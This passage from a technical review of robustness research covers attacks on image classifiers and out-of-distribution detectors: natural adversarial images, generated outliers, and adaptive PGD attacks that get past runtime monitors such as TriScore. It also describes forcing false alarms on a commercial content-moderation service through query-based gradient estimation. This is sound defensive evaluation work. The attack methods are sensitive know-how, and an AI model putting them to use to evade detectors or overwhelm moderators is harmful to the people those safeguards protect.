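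An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A shows that someone who searches can find thousands of clear photographs on which the classifier almost always fails. It does not measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

Selecting images that models fail on also concentrates labelling errors, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found for several vision benchmarks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have wrong labels, and a classifier recognises 90% of the others. Its failures will include 990 correctly labelled images and nearly all the 100 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 9% of the failures, compared with 1% of the original images. A stricter filter that kept only 99 of the correctly labelled images, but still nearly all the mislabelled ones, would raise the share to about half.

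The manual check removed many such images from ImageNet-A, but not all. Li and colleagues had volunteers go through the dataset and discarded 127 images (1.7%) that showed several classes or that nobody could recognise even with the label. One image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "cucumber" showed a pair of eyeshades instead.

The number of labeling errors in ImageNet-A is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* used commercial AI models to look for errors and compared the results with one person's judgements. The models found 65% of the errors the person had marked in other hard ImageNet images, but only 7% of those in ImageNet-A. The person was unsure about 28% of the images and only 86% accurate on images with known answers, so it is hard to tell whether the person or the models were wrong when they disagreed.

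### Filtering with one network

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes ImageNet-A as the ImageNet-class images that most often fool a ResNet-50. This selection biases comparisons between models against ResNet-50. For example, if two classifiers each recognise 90% of photographs and make errors independently, then on the images that the first gets wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%.

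The actual results were very different from this example. DenseNet-121 was not used to select the images, but it still classified only 2.16% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, so most of the failures were not specific to one training run. DeiT-base, which doesn't use convolutions, did better but still failed on more than 70% of the images. An attacker could therefore search for images that fool a public network and use them against another network that they cannot inspect.

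PEcore G's score of 92.6% does not rule out such an attack. The model still mislabels about 555 of the 7,500 images, though the dataset's labels may be wrong for some of those. An attacker could also run the filter again with PEcore G in place of ResNet-50. PEcore G's score on images chosen to fool an older network doesn't show how many new failures the attacker would find.

### Cluttered backgrounds

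Li and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet-A are often smaller than those in ordinary ImageNet images, and the backgrounds are often more cluttered or unusual. A stingray might be on a beach instead of in water. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a label, on 100 random ImageNet-A images. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

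They then had volunteers crop the images around the objects, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object in the network's input, so they repeated the test with the object's size roughly unchanged. Accuracy was then 16.94%, which suggests that removing the background accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

Some of ResNet-50's improvement could come simply from showing it a new view of images that were selected because it failed on the original view. But networks that were not used to select the images also improved. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.85% to 34.80%, and EfficientNet-B7 from 38.09% to 49.29%.

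Backgrounds do not explain all the failures. To study the rest, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 cropped images in which the object takes up a normal share of the picture. They again removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The best classifier they tested scored 49.57%, while two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Both human scores are well below the earlier estimate of 90%, even though the researchers had excluded two other people who scored below 90% on ordinary images.

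Background is a confounding factor for a researcher who wants to know whether networks recognise objects, but it gives an attacker another way to cause errors, often one that is easy to arrange.

### Natural Adversarial Objects

Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, also fail on selected photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) took EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on the 80 object categories of the MSCOCO dataset, and ran it on about 1.9 million photographs from another dataset, OpenImages.

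The researchers looked for cases where the detector, with more than 80% confidence, either gave an object the wrong name or reported one where the annotations had none. This left 43,860 images. Five people then checked each image and removed those with wrong labels, poor bounding boxes, or blurred or partly hidden objects. Only 7,934 images, or 18.1%, passed, so a model's apparent failures need human checking before they can serve as a test. The final set contains about one in 240 of the original photographs.

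Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are correct. EfficientDet-D7's mAP fell from 53.4 on MSCOCO to 13.6 on the new set, a relative drop of 74.5%. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting detections of objects outside MSCOCO's 80 categories as errors, the score rose to 26.6. Unknown objects, such as a shark that the detector called an airplane, account for about a third of the drop. Most of the rest involves objects the detector was trained to recognise.

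The background played a different role here than in ImageNet-A. The researchers cut out objects and placed them in six new scenes, including a forest and an underwater view, and a detector's confidence hardly changed. Detectors are trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects, which may teach them to ignore the surroundings. This helps when the background is misleading, but a detector could have used the water around the shark to tell that it was not an airplane.

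### Generating images near the boundary

An attacker who can't find a suitable image in a photo archive can use an image generator to make one. SynOOD starts from an in-distribution photograph, such as one of a panda. A language model lists what else is in the scene, such as bamboo and a railing, and a diffusion model redraws the picture with those things as its subject. SynOOD then computes the new image's energy score with a ResNet-50 classifier and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise. After three rounds, the image keeps the setting and style of the original but should no longer show its main object. In one example, flowers replaced the lipsticks in the original photograph.

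The loss in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}=m_{\text{out}}-S_{\text{energy}}(x_{\text{syn}})$$

where m_out is a constant. Lowering this loss raises the energy score, so each step makes the generated image look more familiar to ResNet-50. The paper's description of a panda gradually giving way to its background would also fit a step in the opposite direction. An attacker would want the direction in the formula, because it produces new objects that the detector accepts.

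SynOOD is a defensive method that uses 50,000 generated images to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector built on NegLabel. This lowered the detector's FPR95 from 74.7% to 71.7% on near-OOD sets and from 25.7% to 17.1% on far-OOD sets. Training on images made to lie near the boundary helped less with near-OOD inputs than with far-OOD ones. SynOOD also relies on models to judge whether the original object is gone, so some of its "new" images may still show a known class.

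*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method. The method identifies which parts of a photograph determine its class, then makes most of its changes there. A barn can become an airliner while much of the scene around it stays the same.

Other generators produce images like those in ImageNet-A, which show a known class but receive the wrong label. *NatADiff* (2025) reports that its images fool the targeted network about as often as those from leading attacks, and fool other networks much more often. By FID, its images are also closer to known test errors than those from an earlier method that used only the classifier's gradient.

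### Defences that look for altered pixels

Defences against small pixel changes are designed for an attacker who alters a correctly classified image. An ImageNet-A photograph is unaltered, and the model already misclassifies it. The perturbation δ is zero, which is within any perturbation budget, and there is no added noise for a detector to find. Even a guarantee that the label stays the same within 8/255 of the photograph would only ensure that nearby images get the same wrong label.

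Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, did not improve accuracy on the photographs selected for ImageNet-A. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for a normally trained one.

Better accuracy on ImageNet-A does not protect a model against adversarial attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, CLIP ViT-B/16 labels 50.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an adversarial attack alters the images.

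## Detectors tested on images altered to fool the classifier

An attack that ruins a classifier's accuracy may do little harm if a detector rejects the altered images. The OpenOOD benchmark doesn't test whether detectors do this, because none of its images come from an attack. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) adds attacked images to the benchmark and tests 16 post-hoc detectors on them.

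Lorenz and colleagues use only attacks that target the classifier, not the detector. They describe the attacked images as altered in-distribution images, a form of covariate shift, but they score each detector by how well it separates these images from ordinary ones. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues against treating attacked images as OOD, and instead uses adversarial training so that the detector can still detect images from new classes under attack. Whether or not attacked images count as OOD, a runtime monitor should reject one only if the classifier gets it wrong.

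### Four attacks on the classifier

Lorenz and colleagues attacked the test images of each dataset in four ways. PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on the small CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool minimises the total size of the change instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed square, 8 pixels wide on CIFAR and 60 pixels wide on ImageNet. It does not limit the change inside the square, so the result is visible.

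The table shows each classifier's normal accuracy and how often each attack succeeded.

| Data and network | Normal accuracy | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 100% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.2% | 100% | 92.0% | 100% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 99.97% | 93.3% | 100% | 98.5% |

FGSM failed to fool the classifier on about 41% of the CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that rejected every FGSM image would discard many correct classifications. On ImageNet, nearly all the attacks succeeded, so the detection scores come closer to measuring how well a detector finds errors.

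SCALE, one of the 16 detectors, is a successor to ASH that rescales a network's internal feature values before scoring. Its AUROC against PGD on ResNet-50 was 0.20%. The next table gives the AUROC of six other detectors on the same network. ODIN is a variant of MSP that softens the probabilities and slightly changes each input before scoring it. RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

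| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| GRAM | 0.07% | 4.36% | 59.67% | 55.04% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | 15.89% | 72.56% | 65.46% |
| MSP | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| RMDS | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |

The Mahalanobis score is almost perfect against PGD and no better than guessing against FGSM and DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues rate it and RMDS as partly robust and the other 14 detectors as not robust. The Mahalanobis score has an average AUROC of 73.0% over the four attacks, but an attacker can choose which attack to use, and no detector in the table gets above 51% against the most effective of the four.

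The pattern is milder on small images. On CIFAR-10, the energy score has an AUROC of 39.61% against PGD, but the Mahalanobis score stays between 69.86% and 84.48% against all four attacks. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score again detects PGD (84.18%) but is close to chance on FGSM (51.31%) and DeepFool (52.53%).

Lorenz and colleagues also report results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and for Swin-T on the full ImageNet, but these look like a copying error. Every detector has the same AUROC values for both networks, and its FGSM and DeepFool values are also identical. The CIFAR and ResNet-50 results show no such repetition.

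### What an AUROC near zero means

An AUROC of 0.20% means that if ordinary images are randomly paired with attacked ones, SCALE rates the ordinary image as more familiar in only one of every 500 pairs. Its score therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly, but it wrongly rates the attacked images as more familiar.

This has a direct consequence at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary images. Let r be the share of attacked images that the detector rejects there. Every ordinary image above the threshold scores higher than every attacked image below it, so these pairs alone contribute 0.95r to the AUROC:

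$$0.95\,r\le 0.002\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\le 0.21\%$$

SCALE would reject 5% of ordinary images and at most 0.21% of attacked ones. The car's fallback would be more than 20 times as likely to trigger on an ordinary frame as on an attacked one.

The attacker did nothing to raise SCALE's score. For the energy score, at least, the reason lies in the objective that PGD uses against the classifier. The standard classification loss for an image with true label y is the negative logarithm of that label's softmax probability, which expands to

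$$L(x,y)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}-f_y(x)=S_{\text{energy}}(x)-f_y(x)$$

with the temperature set to 1. The first term is the energy score itself. An attack that raises this loss can do so by raising the energy score, by lowering the logit of the true class, or both. PGD also keeps going after the label has changed, and each further step tends to push the wrong class's logit higher.

A made-up example with three classes, of which the first is correct, shows the effect.

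| State of the image | Logits | Label | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10, 4, 2 | Correct | 0.997 | 10.0 |
| Just past the decision boundary | 7, 7.1, 2 | Wrong | 0.523 | 7.7 |
| After many more steps | 3, 25, 2 | Wrong | 1.000 | 25.0 |

DeepFool stops near the second row, where no class has a clear lead and the MSP and energy scores are both low. This is consistent with both scores detecting DeepFool images somewhat better than chance. PGD ends near the third row, where both scores are higher than for the original image.

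The same mechanism probably explains the Mahalanobis result. The logits are a linear function of the previous layer's features, so an extreme logit requires extreme features. These lie far from every class mean, and the Mahalanobis score penalises distance in any direction, including the direction that makes the classifier more confident. FGSM and DeepFool don't have to move the features as far, so the distance stays within its ordinary range.

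### Rejecting images that look too familiar

If attacked images look too familiar, an engineer could add a second threshold to reject inputs with unusually high scores as well as those with unusually low ones. In this test, an upper threshold that rejected another 5% of ordinary images, those with the highest SCALE scores, would catch at least 96% of the PGD images. To derive this bound, let a be the share of attacked images that score below the upper threshold. Each of the rejected ordinary images outscores each of these attacked ones, so 0.05a can be at most 0.002, the share of all pairs of ordinary and attacked images in which the ordinary image scores higher. Therefore a is at most 4%.

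It would do little against FGSM and DeepFool. Images from those attacks tend to have energy scores that mark them as slightly less familiar than ordinary images, and neither threshold would catch most of them because too few have extreme scores.

An attacker who knew about the upper threshold could also avoid it. In the example, the energy score falls from 10.0 to 7.7 as the image crosses the boundary and then climbs to 25.0, so it passes 10.0 again on the way up. The attacker could stop there, or aim for that score from the start instead of maximizing the loss. Logits of 4, 10 and 2 give the wrong label but the same MSP and energy score as the unaltered image, because neither formula depends on which class has the largest logit. No threshold or pair of thresholds on either score could separate those two images.

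A second threshold still has some value because it gives the attacker a narrower target. Measuring how much harder this makes the attack would require an adaptive test, and none of the 16 detectors was tested this way.

### Three signals instead of one

A detector that relies on one signal fails when an attack leaves that signal looking ordinary. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tried to make such attacks harder with TriScore, a post-hoc detector that combines three signals from the same classifier. It needs at most 5,000 ordinary images for calibration and no OOD or attacked images.

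The first signal is a corrected energy score. Some classes tend to get higher logits than others whatever the image shows, so TriScore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

The second signal estimates how close the image is to the decision boundary. TriScore takes the margin Δ, which is the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and measures how quickly it changes as the features h in a late layer change. A straight-line estimate of the distance to the point where the margin vanishes is

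$$d(x)=\frac{\Delta(x)}{\|\nabla_h\Delta(x)\|}$$

With a margin of 6, a slope of 3 gives a distance of 2, and a slope of 0.5 gives a distance of 12. The first prediction is more fragile even though the margins are equal. Neither MSP nor the margin alone would reflect this difference.

TriScore's third signal is consistency. It runs the classifier on a mirrored copy of the image and on one cropped to its central 90%, then compares the class probabilities with those for the original. Flips and small crops rarely change what an ordinary photograph shows. In these tests, between 86% and 97% of ordinary images kept their predicted label, depending on the network and the transformation.

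TriScore expresses each signal in standard deviations from its average on ordinary images, with higher values meaning less familiar. It then gives more weight to any signal that is unusually high for the image in question. If r_j is the amount by which signal j exceeds a preset threshold, or zero if it doesn't, the weights are

$$w_j=\frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}$$

Suppose an image has an energy signal of 0, a boundary signal of 2.5 and a consistency signal of 0.5. Only the boundary signal exceeds its threshold, by 2, so it gets 93% of the weight, and the combined score is 2.35. A plain average would be 1.0, which would mostly hide the one strong signal.

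### TriScore against attacks that ignore it

Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other post-hoc detectors on four ImageNet networks. They used ten attacks aimed at the classifier, including the four from the earlier study, and kept the budget of 4/255 for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten attacks.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Best of the 15 baselines | TriScore |
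|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.64% | 54.60% | 60.39% (PRO) | 62.11% |
| RegNet | 61.40% | 70.29% | 71.09% (PRO) | 72.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.43% | 59.57% | 61.99% (GEN) | 63.11% |
| Swin-T | 59.99% | 59.40% | 65.43% (GEN) | 65.91% |

PRO searches for a small change to each image that affects its score before making a decision. GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are. TriScore has the best average on every network, but it leads by less than two points each time. Its smallest lead, over GEN on Swin-T, is probably not due to sampling error, because a 95% interval for the difference is 0.07 to 0.82 points.

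Much of the gain comes simply from combining detectors. Gursoy and Mansard combined the rankings of GEN, MSP and KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. This combination averaged 66.8% over the four networks, compared with 65.8% for TriScore. However, its score on its worst network is slightly lower than TriScore's, and KNN has to store and search the features of 1.28 million training images.

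TriScore, the detector with the best average, also falls far short of usable protection. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images, it catches 13.2% of the attacked images on ResNet-50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.4% on ViT-B/16 and 6.8% on Swin-T. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch 5%. To catch 95% of the attacked images, TriScore would have to reject 71% to 89% of the ordinary ones.

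At the 5% threshold, the best single signal does at least as well as the combination on every network. But that signal is consistency on ResNet-50, energy on RegNet and boundary distance on the two transformers, so an engineer with no attacked images to test on would not know which to choose.

On OpenOOD's ordinary test sets, TriScore has an average AUROC of 82.67% over the four networks, lower than seven of the baselines. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, has the highest average, 87.12%. SCALE scores highest on ResNet-50, at 88.94%, so a tester who relied on OpenOOD alone might well choose it for that network, even though it accepted nearly every PGD image in the earlier study.

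### Two different results for PGD

Gursoy and Mansard also tested SCALE against PGD on ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, and found an AUROC of 53.14% instead of 0.20%. The difference also appears with other detectors.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Energy, Lorenz and colleagues | Energy, Gursoy and Mansard | MSP, Lorenz and colleagues | MSP, Gursoy and Mansard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.42% | 73.49% | 70.45% | 70.85% |
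| DeepFool | 63.79% | 60.95% | 60.76% | 60.97% |
| PGD | 0.12% | 49.37% | 4.08% | 57.37% |
| Masked PGD | 10.64% | 52.61% | 22.21% | 57.16% |

Neither paper explains the gap. The two studies disagree only on the attacks that take many steps, so the cause is more likely to be how they ran those attacks, for example the step size or the way they stored the altered images, than how they trained the networks. Training can affect detectors, since Krumpl and colleagues found that many post-hoc detectors are tuned to the standard training recipe and get worse under others. It is an unlikely cause here because the two studies agree closely on FGSM and DeepFool. The networks also have similar accuracy (76.2% in the first study, and 75.6% on the 2,000 images that Gursoy and Mansard used for a later test).

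Lorenz and colleagues list Swin-T's ImageNet accuracy as 95.99%, but in the later study it labelled 1,621 of 2,000 images correctly, or 81%. This discrepancy is another reason to set aside the first study's Swin-T results.

An upper threshold works on the PGD images in the first study because their scores are extreme. It would probably catch few of the images in the second study, where an AUROC near 50% suggests that the scores overlap heavily with those of ordinary images. Both studies used an attack with the same name and the same budget, and in neither did the attacker try to influence the detector.

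### JOINT@5 and the adaptive test

AUROC does not measure how often accepted errors occur at the threshold in use. Gursoy and Mansard therefore define JOINT@5 as the share of altered images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, with a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images. For n altered images x′ᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

$$\text{JOINT@5}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x'_i)\neq y_i\ \text{ and }\ S(x'_i)\le\tau_5\Big]$$

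The detector accepts images with low scores here because a high TriScore means an unfamiliar image. If an attack changes 100 images, and the classifier mislabels 90 of them, and the detector accepts 60 of those 90, then JOINT@5 is 60%. The ten images that the classifier still labels correctly don't count toward the 60, whether or not the detector accepts them.

Gursoy and Mansard then attacked their own detector on 2,000 ImageNet images for each network. The attacker had full knowledge of TriScore and took 40 steps of PGD within 4/255. Each step combines a direction that raises the classifier's loss with one that lowers the TriScore. A weight λ sets how much the second direction counts, and at λ = 0 the attack ignores the detector. The table gives JOINT@5 for each weight.

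| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best weight for each network, the attack succeeds on between 86.5% and 99.3% of images. The success rates are almost the same, from 85.1% to 99.4%, among images that the classifier labelled correctly before they were altered, so its errors on unaltered images don't explain the attack's success. The best attacks fool the classifier at least 99.7% of the time, so nearly all the failures are images that TriScore rejects.

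The JOINT@5 of 16.3% at λ = 0 may make TriScore look better against an uninformed attacker than it is. If that attack fools Swin-T nearly every time, as PGD usually does, this figure means that TriScore rejects about 84% of the altered images. Those rejections alone would give an AUROC of at least 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80%. But Gursoy and Mansard report an AUROC of only 62.87% for TriScore against PGD on Swin-T, and over all ten attacks TriScore catches just 6.8% of the images at the same threshold. The results of the adaptive attack don't depend on this comparison.

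The images altered to get past TriScore also got past simpler detectors that the attack had not targeted. MSP, the energy score, GEN and two others accepted at least 99% of them with thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary images. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an adversary who knows about it, and they claim robustness only to attacks that ignore the detector.

### Evidence from classifier-directed tests

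A bad result in a classifier-directed test is strong evidence against a detector. If SCALE accepts almost every image from an attack that ignores it, an attacker can defeat it without knowing it exists. An attacker who does know about it can do at least as well, because they can use the same attack.

We learn much less from a good result. The Mahalanobis score's 99.95% against PGD shows that this version of PGD produces extreme features, but an attacker can avoid them by switching to DeepFool, even without any knowledge of the detector. Such a result is relevant when the attacker knows nothing about the detector, for example when someone copies a published attack on a public classifier and the car's maker has kept its monitor secret. Even then, the tester has to guess which attack that person will copy.

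Classifier-directed tests can also rank systems wrongly. Swin-T with TriScore looked like the safest of the four combinations at λ = 0, but it did worst against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 99.3% of the time. ResNet-50 looked the least safe at λ = 0, while ViT-B/16 did best against the adaptive attack, with 86.5% of attacks succeeding.

A test can also be weak even when the attacker knows the detector. At λ = 4, the attacker has the same knowledge as at λ = 0.25 but puts too much weight on lowering the TriScore relative to changing the label. The success rate on ResNet-50 is 24.2%, less than a third of the rate when the attack ignores the detector. A tester who tried only λ = 4 could have reported that three-quarters of the attacks failed in an adaptive test with full knowledge of TriScore.

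## Attacks aimed at the detector itself, and defences trained against them

An attacker who knows about a detector can optimise an image directly against its score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for spotting altered images and defeated all of them by fitting the attack objective to each defence. Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use. Carlini and Wagner concluded that altered images need not have the properties these methods used to distinguish them from natural ones.

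Azizmalayeri and colleagues later used similar attacks on detectors of new classes, including several defences whose designers had reported good results under attack.

### Four attack conditions

The main test uses CIFAR-10 as the ID data and averages the AUROC over eight OOD sets, which show digits, scenes, flowers, birds and household objects, among other things. The attack is PGD on the detector's score with a budget of 8/255. The researchers measured every detector under four conditions:

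- Clean: all images are unaltered.
- ID attacked: the attacker makes ID images look unfamiliar and leaves the OOD images alone.
- OOD attacked: the attacker makes OOD images look familiar and leaves the ID images alone.
- Both attacked: the attacker does both at once.

| Detector | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
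| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The two transformer detectors have no defence against attacks, while the methods in the other four rows use some form of adversarial training. HAT trains the classifier on attacked ID images, with a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy than the standard method causes. OSAD also trains on attacked ID images, and adds denoising layers and a component that reconstructs the clean image. ALOE trains on both attacked ID images and attacked outliers. OpenMax replaces the softmax with a layer that adjusts the logits using a probability model fitted to each class. ATD is the researchers' own method.

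The transformer with the Mahalanobis score has the best clean result in the table and the worst result when the attacker alters ID images. The features of an ID image start close to a class mean, and moving them away in almost any direction lowers the score. To raise the score of an OOD image, the attacker must move its features close to one of the ten class means. This probably explains why the Mahalanobis score is weaker against attacks on ID images, while MSP, which rises whenever any one class becomes much more probable than the others, is weaker against attacks on OOD images.

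Attacks on both ID and OOD images are much harder to withstand than attacks on only one kind, because they effectively double the attacker's budget. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn either of them into the image halfway between, and no detector can both accept and reject that image.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing under attack. This holds when both sides are attacked, but HAT, OSAD and ALOE all stay above 50% in the table when only one side is attacked, which the researchers consider more realistic.

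### Forced false alarms and missed novelty

In the car from the opening example, an attack on ID images makes the monitor reject ordinary road scenes, so the car keeps stopping unnecessarily, even if the classifier labels every frame correctly.

The AUROC figures give a lower bound on how often this would happen. Take the transformer with the Mahalanobis score and the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of unaltered ID images. Let q be the share of unaltered OOD images that the detector accepts, and a the share of attacked ID images that it still accepts. Every accepted OOD image outscores every rejected ID image, and every accepted ID image outscores every rejected OOD image, so

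$$0.05\,q\le 1-0.995\;\Rightarrow\;q\le 10\%,\qquad a\,(1-q)\le 0.136\;\Rightarrow\;a\le 15\%$$

The detector therefore rejects at least 85% of the attacked ID images, compared with 5% of the unaltered ones. Lowering the threshold to stop these false alarms would let more new objects through.

An attack on OOD images makes the detector miss novel objects, so the car acts on a label for an object that its classifier wasn't trained to recognise. A similar calculation shows that the same detector accepts at least 48% of attacked OOD images, compared with at most 10% of unaltered ones.

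False alarms can also be the attacker's main goal. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable categories, such as "explicit" and "gore". They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise that the service had labelled safe. Without access to the model, they estimated its gradients from its answers, using about 3,000 queries per attack on average. They moved every image into each of the four objectionable categories, with an average confidence of 0.7. Someone who uploaded many such images from fake accounts could keep human moderators busy reviewing harmless content.

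### Defences that looked robust in weaker tests

The original evaluation of OSAD attacked the classifier and then measured how well the detector worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared that test with a direct attack on the detector.

| Defence | Measure | Classifier attacked | Detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classification accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| OSAD | Detection AUROC | 81.3% | 54.4% |
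| ATD | Classification accuracy | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| ATD | Detection AUROC | 91.8% | 83.7% |

Without any attack, OSAD has an AUROC of 82.7%. The attack on the classifier lowered it by only 1.4 points, while the attack on the detector lowered it by 28.3 points. Each attack mainly damages the component it targets, so a tester who ran only the attack on the classifier would conclude that OSAD's detector was almost unaffected.

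The original test of ALOE used too small a budget. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported that ALOE raised AUROC under attack by 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.59 points on CIFAR-100. The test attacked both ID and OOD images, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the budget on CIFAR-10 was only 1/255. When both kinds of image are attacked, ALOE with MSP scores 37.3% at 4/255 and 28.7% at 8/255. The original gain may be real at 1/255, but it didn't carry over to larger changes that are still hard to see.

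### Near-OOD images under attack

Most of the eight OOD sets in the main test are far from CIFAR-10, so their average score is weak evidence of how well a detector handles new classes that resemble the known ones. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 on a near-OOD pair, CIFAR-100 (ID) and CIFAR-10 (OOD). Without an attack, its detection score was slightly above an estimated human score of about 96%.

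Fort altered only the OOD images, 128 of them, and by at most 1/255.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 94.68% | Below 10% |

These figures may understate what an attacker could achieve. Fort ran the attack for 30 steps and estimated each image's score at the point where the change reached 1/255, instead of searching for the most effective change of that size.

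Averaging the scores of two networks helped. At a lower input resolution, the networks reached 69.82% and 68.53% under attack with the relative Mahalanobis score, and averaging their scores gave 78.64%. The paper reports a drop of 9.05 points for the averaged score, but its before and after figures differ by 19.05.

Detection on a far-OOD set was no safer from attack, despite a high score on unaltered images. With house numbers as the new classes, the Mahalanobis score fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, below its result on the near-OOD pair. Fort treats this as weak evidence that far-OOD detection may be more vulnerable.

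The results depend heavily on which pixels the attacker can change. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the transformer's software enlarges them to 384 × 384 before classification. The attack in the table changes the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values. In a test on 32 images, Fort changed the small image before enlargement, and the Mahalanobis score fell only to 93.11%. An attacker who has to upload a small file is much more limited than one who controls everything a high-resolution camera sees.

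Sehwag and colleagues measured how often detectors missed OOD inputs at a fixed threshold, which is closer to how monitors are used. They tested ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, which is trained to give synthetic outliers roughly equal probabilities across classes. Both used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the usual threshold. The table shows the share of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted.

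| Source of OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 46.4% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4% | 47.1% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 42.5% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 4.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 20.9% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN missed less than 22% of the images from any of these sources. The attack pushed each image towards a high-confidence prediction of a randomly chosen known class. It never used ODIN's score, but it still fooled ODIN because ODIN measures confidence. An attack on the classifier can therefore also defeat a confidence-based detector when the starting image is OOD.

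The calibrated classifier looks more robust, but the attack on it must have missed changes that would have worked. Its acceptance rate stayed well short of 100% even when the researchers removed the limit on the change. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with an ordinary ID photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information. ODIN's good result on noise also depends on the network, since nearly all the attacked noise images got through when a different one was used.

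The same researchers made printed signs and logos that a traffic-sign classifier recognised as real traffic signs. Their custom signs produced the intended label in 95.2% of cases over a range of physical conditions. Such a sign is a new object, so a monitor in the car should reject it.

### Training on attacked outliers

Adversarial training on in-distribution images protects mainly against attacks that start from in-distribution images. When Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, it gave the label the attacker wanted for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images, 54.9% of VOC12 images and 87.9% of noise images.

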